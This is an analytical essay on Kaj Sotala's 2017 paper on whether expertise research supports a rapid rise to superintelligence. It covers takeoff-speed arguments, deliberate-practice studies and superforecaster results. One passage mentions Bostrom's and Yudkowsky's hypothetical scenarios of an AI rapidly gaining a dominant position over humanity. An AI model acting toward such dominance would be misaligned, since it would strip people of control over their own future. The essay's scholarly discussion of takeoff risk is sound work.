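# Kaj Sotala on whether research into human expertise supports a rapid rise to superintelligence

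## Before 2016: the dispute over fast takeoff and the research on human experts

Kaj Sotala published *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* in the physics journal *Physica Scripta* in 2017, while working at the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The paper is about superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Sotala asks how much more capable than humans AI could become, and how much time and how many resources it would need to surpass them. He concludes that AI could probably improve on human intelligence by a substantial margin, and he does not rule out that it could gain significant real-world capabilities fairly quickly.

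If AI systems could become powerful enough to take control before anyone can react, society needs different preparations than if they improve over many decades and never get far past the human level. Sotala would have preferred to work from a precise theory of how a mind acquires its abilities, but he judged that AI research had not yet produced one, so he turned to what psychologists had learned about human experts.

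### The case for a fast takeoff

"Takeoff" is the usual name for AI's progress from roughly human level to far beyond it. A chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses how long this would take, and *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises the chapter. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. For the wider dispute, it is enough to call a takeoff fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years or decades.

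Bostrom models the speed of improvement as optimization power, the effort that goes into making a system smarter, divided by recalcitrance, how hard it is to make the system smarter. He expects the effort to grow once AI reaches human level, at first because success attracts money and attention, and later because the system does much of the work on itself. After what he calls the crossover, the point at which a system's own actions become the main driver of its improvement, each gain in intelligence speeds up the next. Recalcitrance may well fall too. For example, a project could buy much more hardware, or a system that had learned to read could get through the internet very quickly. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued in 2008 that a rapid leap in intelligence was possible,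 and both men described hypothetical cases in which an AI rapidly gains a dominant position over humanity.

The argument was among the most controversial in the book. The person who wrote the reading-group post did not think it held. One objection in the comments was that a project approaching human level would probably have already bought the hardware and read the internet. The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky at length, doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, thought faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes.

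### Why an unpredictable world might limit intelligence

Sotala's paper deals with a different objection. Monica Anderson (2010) and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2016) had argued that the world is too complex to predict far ahead, and that this limits what any intelligence can gain from being smarter.

Weather forecasting illustrates the argument. The atmosphere can vary in an enormous number of ways, and forecasters have a limited number of measurements, so every forecast starts with small errors that grow over time. Suppose the errors double every two days. A forecaster who halves the initial error then gains two more days of useful forecast. Gaining ten more days requires an initial error 32 times smaller, and gaining twenty requires one about a thousand times smaller. In general, if the error starts at size e, doubles every T days and spoils the forecast once it reaches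 size E, the forecast stays useful for T × log₂(E/e) days. Each additional T days requires halving the initial error again, which is why Sotala writes that, for many kinds of prediction, predicting further ahead requires exponentially more measurements.

Faster computers do not remove the problem. The computation needed for an exact simulation also grows very rapidly as the horizon lengthens, so forecasters use simplified models. The simplifications introduce errors, which accumulate too. In the September 2016 draft, which predates peer review, Sotala quotes Lawrence: "Further computational power doesn't help you in this instance, because uncertainty dominates."

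This argument extends to intelligence because an agent has to predict the results of its choices to choose well. If predictions become useless beyond some horizon, a superhuman mind can't predict any better there than anyone else, and past a certain point additional intelligence brings little benefit. The objection is especially strong against Sotala because he defines capability as the ability to learn, from little data, which actions best further one's goals. He also accepts that the same considerations would apply to predicting human societies.

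Sotala does not dispute the limits, but replies that their existence does not show that humans are close to them, or that an AI would need a long time to pass from below the human level to above it. This is a point of logic and gives no evidence about where the limits are. The weather example does not show whether the best human forecasters are just below the limit or far below it. To make progress, one has to know what human skill consists of and what holds it back, and Sotala looked for this in the research on expertise.

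### What experts know that novices do not

The psychologist Gary Klein, whose 1999 book Sotala draws on, found that carefully comparing all the options, which people often picture as good decision-making, is more typical of novices. Novices have to reason their way to an answer, and they often do badly because they cannot tell which facts are relevant. In Klein's alternative, the recognition-primed decision model, an experienced firefighter arrives at a fire and recognises it as, say, a typical garage fire. The firefighter then also knows which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what should happen next, and how one normally responds. Ideally, the firefighter knows at once what to do without comparing options.

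When the situation is unfamiliar, the expert falls back on mental simulation, imagining how the situation arose or what an action would do. A firefighter planning a difficult rescue might imagine attaching the harness to one point on the victim's body, then another, checking each time whether the strain would be dangerous. The simulation is only as good as the firefighter's knowledge of how a harness strains the body.

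Klein's best-known case concerns a lieutenant whose crew was fighting a kitchen fire in a one-storey house. Spraying it with water had little effect. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor they had been standing on collapsed just after they left, because the main fire was in a basement he did not know existed. At first he attributed the decision to extrasensory perception. A later interview showed that several of his expectations had failed together. The water should have worked, a small kitchen fire should not have made the room so hot, and a fire that hot should have been loud. In Sotala's reading, intuition is an automatic comparison of the present situation with stored knowledge of similar ones, and the person cannot always state the reasons behind it. The story illustrates the idea well, but it is a single case explained after the fact, and cases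 in which a crew left a building that did not collapse are rarely retold.

Sotala calls the stored knowledge "mental representations", a term he takes from the psychologist Anders Ericsson. Ericsson uses it for any structure in the mind that corresponds to something the brain is thinking about. One example is the image that the words "Mona Lisa" bring to mind, which is more detailed for some people than for others. Experts use their representations to understand a situation, predict what will happen and decide what to do, and as a standard for judging their own performance.

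People build these structures through practice. A beginner tries something, sees what happens, and forms a rough expectation of what would happen next time. Refining that expectation takes feedback, since a person who only repeats an action can make the same mistake for years. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, describe this process in music, where Ericsson did his most influential work. A teacher picks out something the student could improve before the next lesson and suggests an exercise for it. The student forms an idea of how the passage should sound, plays it, hears the difference and tries again. Ericsson named this "deliberate practice".

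### When experience teaches and when it does not

In some occupations, experienced practitioners are hardly better than beginners. Sotala reproduces two lists that the psychologist James Shanteau compiled in 1992, one of professions agreed to perform well and one of professions agreed to perform poorly. The first includes chess masters, test pilots, accountants, astronomers, grain inspectors and weather forecasters. The second includes stock brokers, parole officers, psychiatrists, court judges, intelligence analysts and astrologers.

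Shanteau's explanation relies heavily on feedback. A weather forecaster does the same task repeatedly, using the same criteria, soon learns whether each forecast was right, and has formal tools for finding out why it was wrong. An intelligence analyst may face a new kind of problem each time, with different clues, and may never learn how it turned out. When the outcome is known, people can still disagree about what it meant. The analyst therefore has little to learn from, even after many years on the job.

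The contrast is persuasive, but most of the poor performers judge people, while most of the good ones judge soil, livestock, stars, chess positions or accounts. Feedback is worse when the subject is human behaviour, but human behaviour may also be inherently harder to predict, and the two lists are not enough to separate these explanations.

Daniel Kahneman and Klein examined that second possibility in a 2009 paper. Kahneman came from a research tradition focused on experts' mistakes and Klein from one focused on the strengths of their intuition, and they wanted to know when each was right. Their answer depends on a domain's validity, which is high if observable cues are stably related to later events or to the results of possible actions. Firefighting and medicine have fairly high validity, while predicting the value of individual stocks or long-term political events has almost none. A domain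 can have high validity and still involve a lot of luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but better moves reliably improve their odds. Skilled intuition requires validity, along with prolonged practice, quick and clear feedback, and sufficient talent.

Weather forecasting served earlier as an example of how quickly prediction fails, yet Shanteau lists forecasters among the successes. People can become very good at predicting events within a certain period even when nobody can predict beyond it.

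Kahneman and Klein were more pessimistic about politics. Sotala's draft, but not the published paper, quotes their discussion of Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, in which highly educated experts did no better over the long term than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. They added a thought experiment, which the published paper keeps: if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, but nobody can say how.

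The thought experiment is hard to answer, but the inference from Tetlock's results is weaker. That experts and newspaper readers failed alike shows what people could do with the information and feedback they had, but doesn't establish that no forecaster of any kind could do better. Kahneman and Klein also didn't specify how long "long-term" is. Sotala adds in a footnote, citing a later book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, that people can predict geopolitical events with reasonable accuracy up to about a year ahead, and that accuracy then declines towards chance at three to five years.

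### How much practice explains

Sotala cites Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, as evidence that practice helps more in predictable domains. This meta-analysis statistically pooled 88 earlier studies with 11,135 participants. The average correlation between accumulated practice and performance was 0.35. The square of the correlation gives the share of variance explained, so differences in practice accounted for about 12 percent of the variance in performance.

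Practice explained more of the variance in more predictable activities: 24 percent in highly predictable ones such as running, 12 percent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 percent in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Sotala reports this pattern. It fits what Kahneman and Klein had said, though predictability here is not the same as validity. Macnamara and colleagues rated how much the surroundings can change while a person is planning and acting, and how many actions are possible. Poker might score low on that scale even though its cues are perfectly valid. Even in the most predictable activities, about three quarters of the variance had some other source.

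The authors later published a correction. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, give the revised figures:

| Activity | Variance explained, as first published | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 14% |
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | less than 1% | 1% |

The revision changed no domain's figure by more than about two percentage points. It covered only the domains, so the 24, 12 and 4 percent for the levels of predictability are the original figures and might also change a little if revised. The figure for professions, which include the kinds of work most like those Shanteau discussed, comes from only seven results and 321 people.

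Ericsson and Harwell objected that the meta-analysis counted many activities, such as competitions, that were not deliberate practice in Ericsson's sense. They kept only the studies that met stricter criteria and found that practice explained 29 percent of the variance, or 61 percent after a correction for measurement error. The correction is legitimate in principle, because people don't reliably remember how much they practised, and unreliable measures make a correlation look weaker than it is. In a further reply, *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020), Ericsson noted that two of his critics had co-written an analysis in which factors related to practice accounted for over half of the variance in peak chess ratings.

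Hambrick and colleagues answered that Ericsson had changed his criteria for deliberate practice. In an earlier commentary he had rejected 87 of their 88 studies, including several he had once cited as evidence for deliberate practice and some he had written himself. When Hambrick and colleagues compared five meta-analyses from different research groups, practice always explained a sizeable share of the differences between people, but in most cases it left a larger share unexplained. Their argument seems stronger than Ericsson's, because a definition that excludes nearly every study, including some of his own, is difficult to test.

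The original evidence has also weakened. In 1993 Ericsson and two colleagues reported that the best violinists at a music academy had accumulated more than 10,000 hours of practice by the age of 20, compared with about 7,800 for good violinists and 4,600 for the least accomplished. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (2019) repeated the study because the original effect, 0.70, was well above the average of 0.48 for music. It found a substantial but considerably smaller effect, and practice no longer separated every level of skill.

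This dispute affects Sotala's argument less than one might think, because it is about whether hours of practice explain differences between people, such as why one violinist is better than another. Hambrick and colleagues regard it as uncontroversial that training is necessary for expertise and can produce massive improvement in one person. They cite a student who could at first repeat the usual seven random digits and, after more than 200 hours of training, could repeat 79. Sotala needs only this claim about individual improvement, that a mind develops its representations by practising with feedback.

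The variation in skill that practice hours don't explain is still relevant to Sotala, since it suggests that some learners get more out of the same experience. In one chess club, the players who became masters had needed anywhere from about 3,000 to more than 23,000 hours. Ullén (2024), in *Testing the Deliberate Practice Theory*, looked for a genetic contribution by testing how well 6,471 twins could tell musical sounds apart. Genes accounted for a larger share of the differences among people who had practised more, because practice narrowed the differences due to environment and left the genetic ones as large as before. Ericsson's theory implies the opposite, that practice eventually overrides inherited differences. However, the test measures only listening, which is one part of playing well.

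Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed data on 34,839 adults at international level, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, leading chess players and famous composers. Among young and less accomplished performers, more practice in one's own discipline goes with better results, as earlier research had found. But compared with adults just below them, world-class adults had practised less in their own field, had tried more disciplines early on, and had improved more slowly at first. Everyone in that comparison had already trained for years, so it doesn't suggest that beginners should practise less. It does fit poorly with any account in which expertise comes only from accumulating experience within a domain. As a starting point for research, Güllich and colleagues offer the explanation, among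 others, that varied early practice makes people better at learning later on.

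## The 2017 paper on how far AI could surpass human experts

Sotala answers the question of how far AI could surpass people with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. To be capable is to learn, from little data, which actions best further one's goals.
2. Human experts do this with mental representations, which they use to recognise situations and to simulate what might happen.
3. The capabilities of an advanced AI would depend, at least in part, on models that do the same job.
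4. Some people predict much better than others, and even the best are held back by features of the human mind, such as a small working memory, that an AI need not share.
5. AI could therefore improve substantially on human intelligence, even though prediction has real limits.

Each step makes the conclusion more plausible without proving it. Most of the evidence comes from a forecasting tournament and from what machine-learning systems could do by 2017.

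### What counts as capability

The definition goes back to the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had collected 70 earlier definitions from psychologists, AI researchers, dictionaries and professional bodies. Some list particular abilities, such as planning or learning quickly. Legg and Hutter reply that their definition covers these abilities, because they help people achieve goals, and that it also leaves room for a mind that succeeds by other means.

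In the formal version, an agent acts at each step and receives an observation and a reward. Its intelligence is the reward it can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes one more bit to describe counts half as much.

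An agent that needs fewer observations to learn which actions are rewarded will usually collect more reward. Sotala therefore treats intelligence as learning and prediction, and defines capability in those terms. His definition is narrower than Bostrom's idea of superintelligence, which includes minds that are merely faster than ours and large collectives of lesser minds. It fits best with what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, a mind that is vastly smarter than ours but not necessarily faster. Some of the advantages Sotala describes, such as pursuing many lines of inquiry at once, look more like features of the other two kinds.

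### From human experts to AI systems

Neither people nor machines can examine every possibility, so both have to find regularities that make the world predictable. Klein's experts learn which few cues matter and ignore the rest, and machine learning is meant to do the same. In older systems, programmers chose which features of the data to use. Deep learning systems, built from many layers of artificial neurons, find useful features largely on their own. Sotala also sees a parallel in deep reinforcement learning, where a system learns to estimate how valuable a situation is and acts to reach situations with high estimates. A diver similarly learns what a good dive feels like and tries to reproduce the feeling.

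In the 2016 draft, Sotala called this a strong reason to expect AI systems to develop "roughly human-like mental representations", since those of human experts are in a sense the best solution to the problem. The published paper is more cautious. It uses "mental representations" only for people and "models" for machines, and it acknowledges that the models of the time were much more limited and that engineers design them to run well on computers, whether or not they resemble a brain. It claims only that at least some of an AI's models will probably resemble an expert's representations, because they too will use the fewest cues that allow a quick and correct decision.

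Sotala reasons that there is no advantage in using more data than a correct decision requires. But people rely on few cues because their attention and memory are limited, and a system that can easily process thousands of cues has less reason to do so. A better argument would have been that irrelevant cues mislead a learner when data are scarce, since Sotala defines capability as learning from little data. Even so, two systems that each rely on a few cues can rely on different ones.

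Sotala's conclusion would be stronger if an AI's models were better than human representations, but he sets that possibility aside because his case doesn't need it. His argument is weaker if machine models lack something that human ones have, because the evidence about experts might then not apply to machines. Sotala adds that nobody has offered a serious alternative account of expertise. That is a fair reason to adopt this account as a working assumption, but it is weak evidence about machines.

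### The forecasting tournament

For simulation, Sotala relies mainly on the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could update them until each question closed. After the first year, the project named its 60 best performers, about the top 2 percent, superforecasters and put them in five elite teams.

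Tetlock and Gardner's book describes how the superforecaster Bill Flack approached the question of whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. Flack first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after several years. He then listed the ways it could have got there: Israel or Palestinian enemies might have poisoned Arafat, or someone might have contaminated the body later to incriminate Israel. Each possibility raised the chance of a positive test, and each could be broken down further. For example, to poison Arafat, Israel would have needed polonium, a way to administer it and a willingness to take the risk.

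The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. In November 2014 a superforecaster considered whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production. The country's large reserves allowed it to live with low prices. It needed money for social spending, but its rulers might also think that cuts were futile. The forecaster settled on an 80 percent chance of "no". The two possible scores were:

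- No cuts: (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08
- Cuts: (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28

The Saudis did not support cuts, so the forecast scored 0.08. Someone who always says 80 percent and is right 80 percent of the time will average 0.32, so a much lower average requires forecasts that are both more confident and correct.

Sotala reports that superforecasters scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants. On yes-or-no questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.25 by being about 85 percent sure each time, and 0.37 by being about 75 percent sure. He also reports that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were at 100 days, and that they improved their score to 0.07 by the end of the second year.

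The last figure is a misreading. Mellers and colleagues give 0.07 as the superforecasters' second-year average for forecasts made in the last week before a question closed, when everyone finds prediction easier. Their second-year figures, for questions open at least a month, include these:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
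| Teams with probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

The superforecasters were far ahead of everyone else at every stage, which is what matters for Sotala's argument. They did not improve from 0.25 to 0.07 over a year.

The other two comparisons come from Tetlock and Gardner's book and do not appear in the article. The first-year gap probably exaggerates the difference in skill, because the project chose the superforecasters for doing well that year and some of them will have been lucky. The lucky ones should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but Mellers and colleagues found no such decline, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers 2015) reports the same for two years in a row. By then the superforecasters were also working with other excellent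 forecasters, so the later results reflect both their own skill and the benefit of working together.

Superforecasters also worked harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. Frequent updating cannot easily explain their lead in the first week, but researching the questions more carefully might. Sotala can accept effort as an explanation, since an AI would not get tired of checking the news, but it weakens the inference that superforecasters did better because they ran larger mental simulations.

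There is good evidence that ordinary forecasters were not close to the limits of prediction. About 45 minutes of training in probabilistic reasoning improved their accuracy, and the benefit lasted through the forecasting year. Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far the best forecasters are from the limit.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

Sotala also says that superforecasters outperformed professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. This would be striking because the superforecasters had no special expertise in most of the subjects. In a footnote he warns that the claim rests on a 2013 column by David Ignatius of the *Washington Post*, who had heard from a project participant that superforecasters did about 30 percent better than the average analyst. The intelligence agencies neither confirmed nor denied it, but Tetlock said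 he believed it.

The warning was justified. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), written for the consultancy Arb Research, reports a search for every study that compared the two groups. People usually support the 30 percent figure with an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which found a Brier score of 0.15 for the project and 0.23 for the analysts, a reduction of about 35 percent. But the 0.15 came from the project's most accurate method of combining forecasts from a much larger group of participants. The method gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the result closer to 0 or 1. The analysts' score came from an internal prediction market, where people trade on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast.

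When both sides used a prediction market, they did about equally well. The plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. So technicalities and colleagues attribute part of the 35 percent to the method of combining forecasts, and nobody knows how well the analysts would have done with the better method. An estimate quoted by the research group AI Impacts in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* supports this. According to that estimate, the project beat the analysts' market by 25 or 30 percent, and superforecasters beat the project's market by about as much.

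Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since said it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst in that study. It is also unclear whether the analysts were acting as experts, since a specialist on one region could forecast events in another. In a separate study, the best that technicalities and colleagues found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

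Sotala's argument still works without the comparison. It requires large differences in accuracy between people with access to similar information, which the tournament shows. But he loses evidence that a good general method can make up for a lack of expertise and of access to secret information.

### Larger simulations and parallel attention

According to Klein, people's mental simulations usually contain about three causal factors and six steps from one state to the next, perhaps because working memory cannot hold more. Superforecasters discussed many more factors. But the forecaster who thought the Saudis would refuse to cut production described the answer as feeling "no-ish", and Sotala takes this as a sign that even superforecasters combine factors partly by feel. An AI could put the factors into an explicit simulation whose rules it could inspect and correct. Computer models already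 handled thousands or tens of thousands of variables, though Sotala expected that combining very different kinds of knowledge in one simulation would take much more memory and computing power.

Sotala does not think accuracy requires an enormous number of variables. Superforecasters had many questions to answer, and some spent only a few hours a day on them, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors than other people. In an example from Klein's book, a professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict how the Polish economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less sophisticated experts named only inflation and unemployment, ran no simulation and relied mostly on ideology. The professor was right in many respects, but unemployment rose more slowly than predicted because the government was slower to close unproductive plants than it had promised. Sotala suggests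 adding the government's caution to the next model.

That lesson is easier to draw in hindsight. A variable for caution helps only if the forecaster can estimate it beforehand, and every added variable brings relationships that someone has to learn from data. Weather models can be very large because physics supplies many of the equations. Politics has no comparable equations, so a larger political simulation might just contain more guesses. The superforecasters' success is also weak evidence that larger models predict better if, as Sotala thinks, they used only slightly more factors than others, because they may have chosen or weighed those factors better.

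His other proposed advantage is parallel attention. A person who stops to study polonium testing has to keep the original question in mind and decide when to return to it. An AI could assign each subquestion to a separate process and have another process combine the results. Sotala illustrates this by adapting LIDA, a computer model of the mind in which groups of small programs compete to direct attention. Normally one group wins, and the system acts on the information that group selected. In Sotala's variation, every group above some threshold starts its own stream. One stream might investigate Saudi finances while another studies oil demand. The streams share memory, and a supervising stream allocates resources. He does not predict that AI would work this way.

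Human teams provide some evidence that parallel work helps. Sotala says they beat individuals with similar training by 0.05 to 0.10 Brier points in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. The first range matches the data for the last week of a question, but the second matches the data for the first week. Using the last week for both years would make the second range 0.08 to 0.10, which helps his case slightly. He expects an AI to gain more than a team does, because team members must each read much of the same material and can share what they learn only as fast as they can write and read.

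However, having many forecasters helps partly because they differ from one another. Mellers and colleagues note that when people forecast independently, their errors tend to cancel out. Streams that share one memory and one way of reasoning could all make the same mistake. The tournament's teams gained more from sharing information than they lost in independence, but their members were different people. AI forecasting has advanced since then. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a prediction from a February 2026 summary that AI would surpass top human forecasters within a few years, though the company disputes how well the summary represented the full report.

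### Patterns that people miss

A simulation also needs accurate knowledge of how its parts behave. Sotala argues that AI could find patterns in domains that people consider unpredictable, because a domain's validity depends partly on the observer. Weather forecasting once relied mostly on guesswork, and became much more valid when meteorologists developed better theories.

Kahneman and Klein define validity as a stable relationship between cues and outcomes. As people came to understand the atmosphere, they could use more of its regularity, but the atmosphere itself did not become more regular. The example shows that a domain can seem impossible to predict because its observers are ignorant, but not which of the domains that seem that way today are like this.

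Sotala suggests the behaviour of individual people as one candidate. In 2013, Kosinski and colleagues used Facebook "likes" to predict private traits. They found, for example, that men who liked a page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" were more likely to be heterosexual, a link few human experts would have thought of. In 2015, Youyou and colleagues used likes to produce personality profiles that were slightly more accurate than those made by people's friends. Sotala expects that more sophisticated modelling could probably make better predictions from the same data.

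Both studies tested inferences about what a person is like now, which is easier than predicting what will happen to them. Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested such predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in 2020. They gave 160 research teams detailed survey data on several thousand families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. Even the best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables.

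This counts against Sotala's expectation that better modelling would extract much more from the same data, at least for this kind of data. Larger or more detailed records might still help, since a few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning and a survey every few years misses most of what happens in a child's life.

Sotala's other example is AlphaGo, the Go program that defeated the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016. It had learned which board patterns lead to victory, and some of its moves struck professionals as creative and new. This is better evidence that people can miss important patterns even after studying a domain for a very long time. But Go has fixed rules and a program can simulate it perfectly, so the result is weaker evidence about politics or people's lives.

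### Black swans and adaptation

Nassim Taleb argued in 2007 that history depends heavily on "black swans", events so improbable that nobody prepares for them. If so, an AI that is excellent at ordinary prediction could still miss what matters most. Sotala accepts that AI might be unable to foresee some very rare events, and borrows a reply from Tetlock and Gardner. Superforecasters have shown no ability to predict an attack like that of 11 September 2001, but once it has happened, they can forecast whether the United States will threaten military action and whether the Taliban will hand over Osama bin Laden.

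The tournament began ten years after the attack, so this is an inference from similar questions and not a record of forecasts about 2001. The inference is most convincing for the first few weeks. The wars that followed lasted many years, and much of the attack's historical importance lies in consequences that were much harder to foresee.

A smaller surprise in the tournament shows how skilled forecasters can fail. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the usual rate for such events, and sensibly lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than untrained individuals, who scored 1.31.

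Sotala argues more broadly that a capable AI would not need to foresee everything. He considers a single plan that covers every possibility "surely impossible". Skilled players of most games cannot work out a winning strategy from the first move either, but they respond to each new position better than a novice and usually win. He concludes that there is "a reasonable chance" that AI could substantially outperform humans in many domains. The comparison with games works best where an AI soon learns the results of its actions and can recover from mistakes.

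## From the 2016 draft to the 2017 paper: how quickly AI could get there

Sotala's other question is how quickly AI could reach superhuman ability. He considers how soon an AI could run larger simulations than people can, and how soon it could learn the patterns that go into them. He uses nearly the same words in the 2016 draft and the 2017 paper, but reaches noticeably different conclusions about speed.

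### Hardware and algorithms

A larger simulation needs more computing power, or software that uses the available power more efficiently. Sotala points out that human working memory is unlike a computer's memory, so someone running a simulated brain could not enlarge its working memory by installing more chips. Psychologists have suggested that people with better working memory are better at separating relevant from irrelevant information, an ability that may depend on how the brain's networks are organised. Sotala therefore treats working memory as more of a software problem, though he notes that general mental ability has a correlation of about 0.4 with brain size measured by imaging.

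Sotala finds hardware progress hard to predict and expects more from algorithms, since improving them takes mostly mathematics and programming. He thinks mathematical skill consists largely of knowing many methods and results and recognising which ones fit a problem. The theorem-proving programs of the time could identify valid steps but not the ones worth trying. He thought that deep reinforcement learning, given a large library of worked proofs, might supply this intuition, and later AI results in mathematics support him. An AI with that mathematical skill could then write better software for itself.

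Chess offers some evidence that algorithms can improve faster than hardware. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) notes that exponentially more computing power makes a fixed chess program only linearly stronger, but that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than the machines running them. However, changes to a chess program are unusually easy to test, because programmers can have it play more games. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Brian Tomasik doubted that a single insight would produce a dramatic leap. He guessed that the most groundbreaking advances in machine learning might halve error rates, which is commercially important but far less than a fast takeoff would need.

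Sotala also borrows Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees. Brain size responds quickly to selection, so if greater intelligence required only a larger brain, evolution should have got from chimpanzees to humans sooner. Better algorithms must therefore have been necessary too. But the human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so steady gains in intelligence cannot always require exponentially more hardware. Sotala concludes that fairly limited improvements could make an AI drastically more intelligent.

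The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is suggestive, but it is a single case, and nobody has a unit for measuring the gap in intelligence. If each doubling brought a fixed gain, a fourfold increase would put humans two gains ahead of chimpanzees, and we could not rule that out without knowing how large each gain was. Some of the human advantage also comes from culture. Tomasik notes that human genes have changed little in the last 10,000 years while culture has changed enormously, partly through slow trial and error. Even a small improvement can take a very long time to find, so the chimpanzee case is better evidence about how much intelligence a modest change can add than about how soon anyone will discover that change.

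### Learning faster, and from less data

An AI would also have to learn how the parts of its simulations behave. As evidence that it could learn faster than people, Sotala first cites differences among people. Cognitive ability predicts school results, social and economic success, and how much workers gain from experience on the job. Child prodigies perform at the level of adult professionals before adolescence, despite having had less time to train. Sotala cites Ruthsatz and colleagues, who found that prodigies depend heavily on high general IQs, exceptional working memories and close attention to detail.

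McPherson and Renwick's study of young musicians suggests how working memory might affect learning. Children who already played another instrument learned faster. The researchers thought this was partly because these children could read music automatically, which left more attention for the new instrument. Some pupils also made far fewer errors the second time they played a piece, which suggests they remembered what had gone wrong. Slower learners seemed not to notice their mistakes, or to have forgotten them by the next attempt.

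Sotala infers that an AI with a large working memory could learn a complicated skill all at once, whereas a piano teacher would have a pupil practise each hand separately. It could also study all its experience as closely as a chess student studies a grandmaster's game, a level of attention that people can sustain only for a limited time. He thinks it "at least plausible" that theoretical research and in-house experiments could improve an AI's equivalents of memory and attention. Such a system might need less data and time than people do.

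The evidence from musicians fits the idea that working memory is a bottleneck, but the quicker children had more previous experience, and nobody showed that they had larger working memories. If working memory is partly the ability to pick out what is relevant, as Sotala suggests, then giving an AI more of it means solving much of the learning problem first. Sotala also has to address Ericsson's claim that practice matters rather than talent. He answers in a footnote that deliberate practice applies only to fields with objective standards and strong competition, which are the fields AI can master without general intelligence. That reply is reasonable, but it weakens his case a little because several of his examples of efficient learning come from music and chess.

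Sotala then asks whether more intelligence keeps helping people at the very top of the human range. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people, whom researchers identified between 1972 and 1997. Sotala reports these results for people within the top 1 percent of ability, with figures for the general population where he gives them:

| Achievement | General population | Bottom quarter of the top 1% | Top quarter of the top 1% | Top one in 10,000 |
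|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | about 1% | 20% | 32% | not given |
| Tenure at a top-50 US university | not given | 0.4% | 3% | not given |
| Patent | 1% | 3.8% | 7.5% | 19% |

The patent figures show no sign of levelling off. The tenure figures are less reliable, because they come from just two of the study's cohorts and 0.4 percent of a quarter of 5,000 people is only about five people.

It is less clear what the achievements measure. A patent depends on someone's field, employer and ambition as well as on ability, and universities select doctoral students partly by tests like those that identify talented children. Someone might also earn more patents by having better ideas, without learning faster. The review by Güllich and colleagues gives a reason for caution about inferring faster learning from achievement, since world-class adults had at first improved more slowly than people who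 performed just below them. The study of talented children does make it unlikely that extra ability stops being useful below the top of the human range, which is most of what Sotala takes from it.

Extending the trend beyond humans is harder. If ability follows a normal curve, the top 1 percent starts at an IQ of about 135 and the top one in 10,000 at about 156, so the comparison covers a fairly narrow range. Those people also share the same basic brain design, while an AI might improve in quite different ways.

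Sotala has a separate argument for expecting further gains. Human intelligence faces several biological limits:

- The birth canal restricts the size of the brain.
- Brain cells use a lot of energy.
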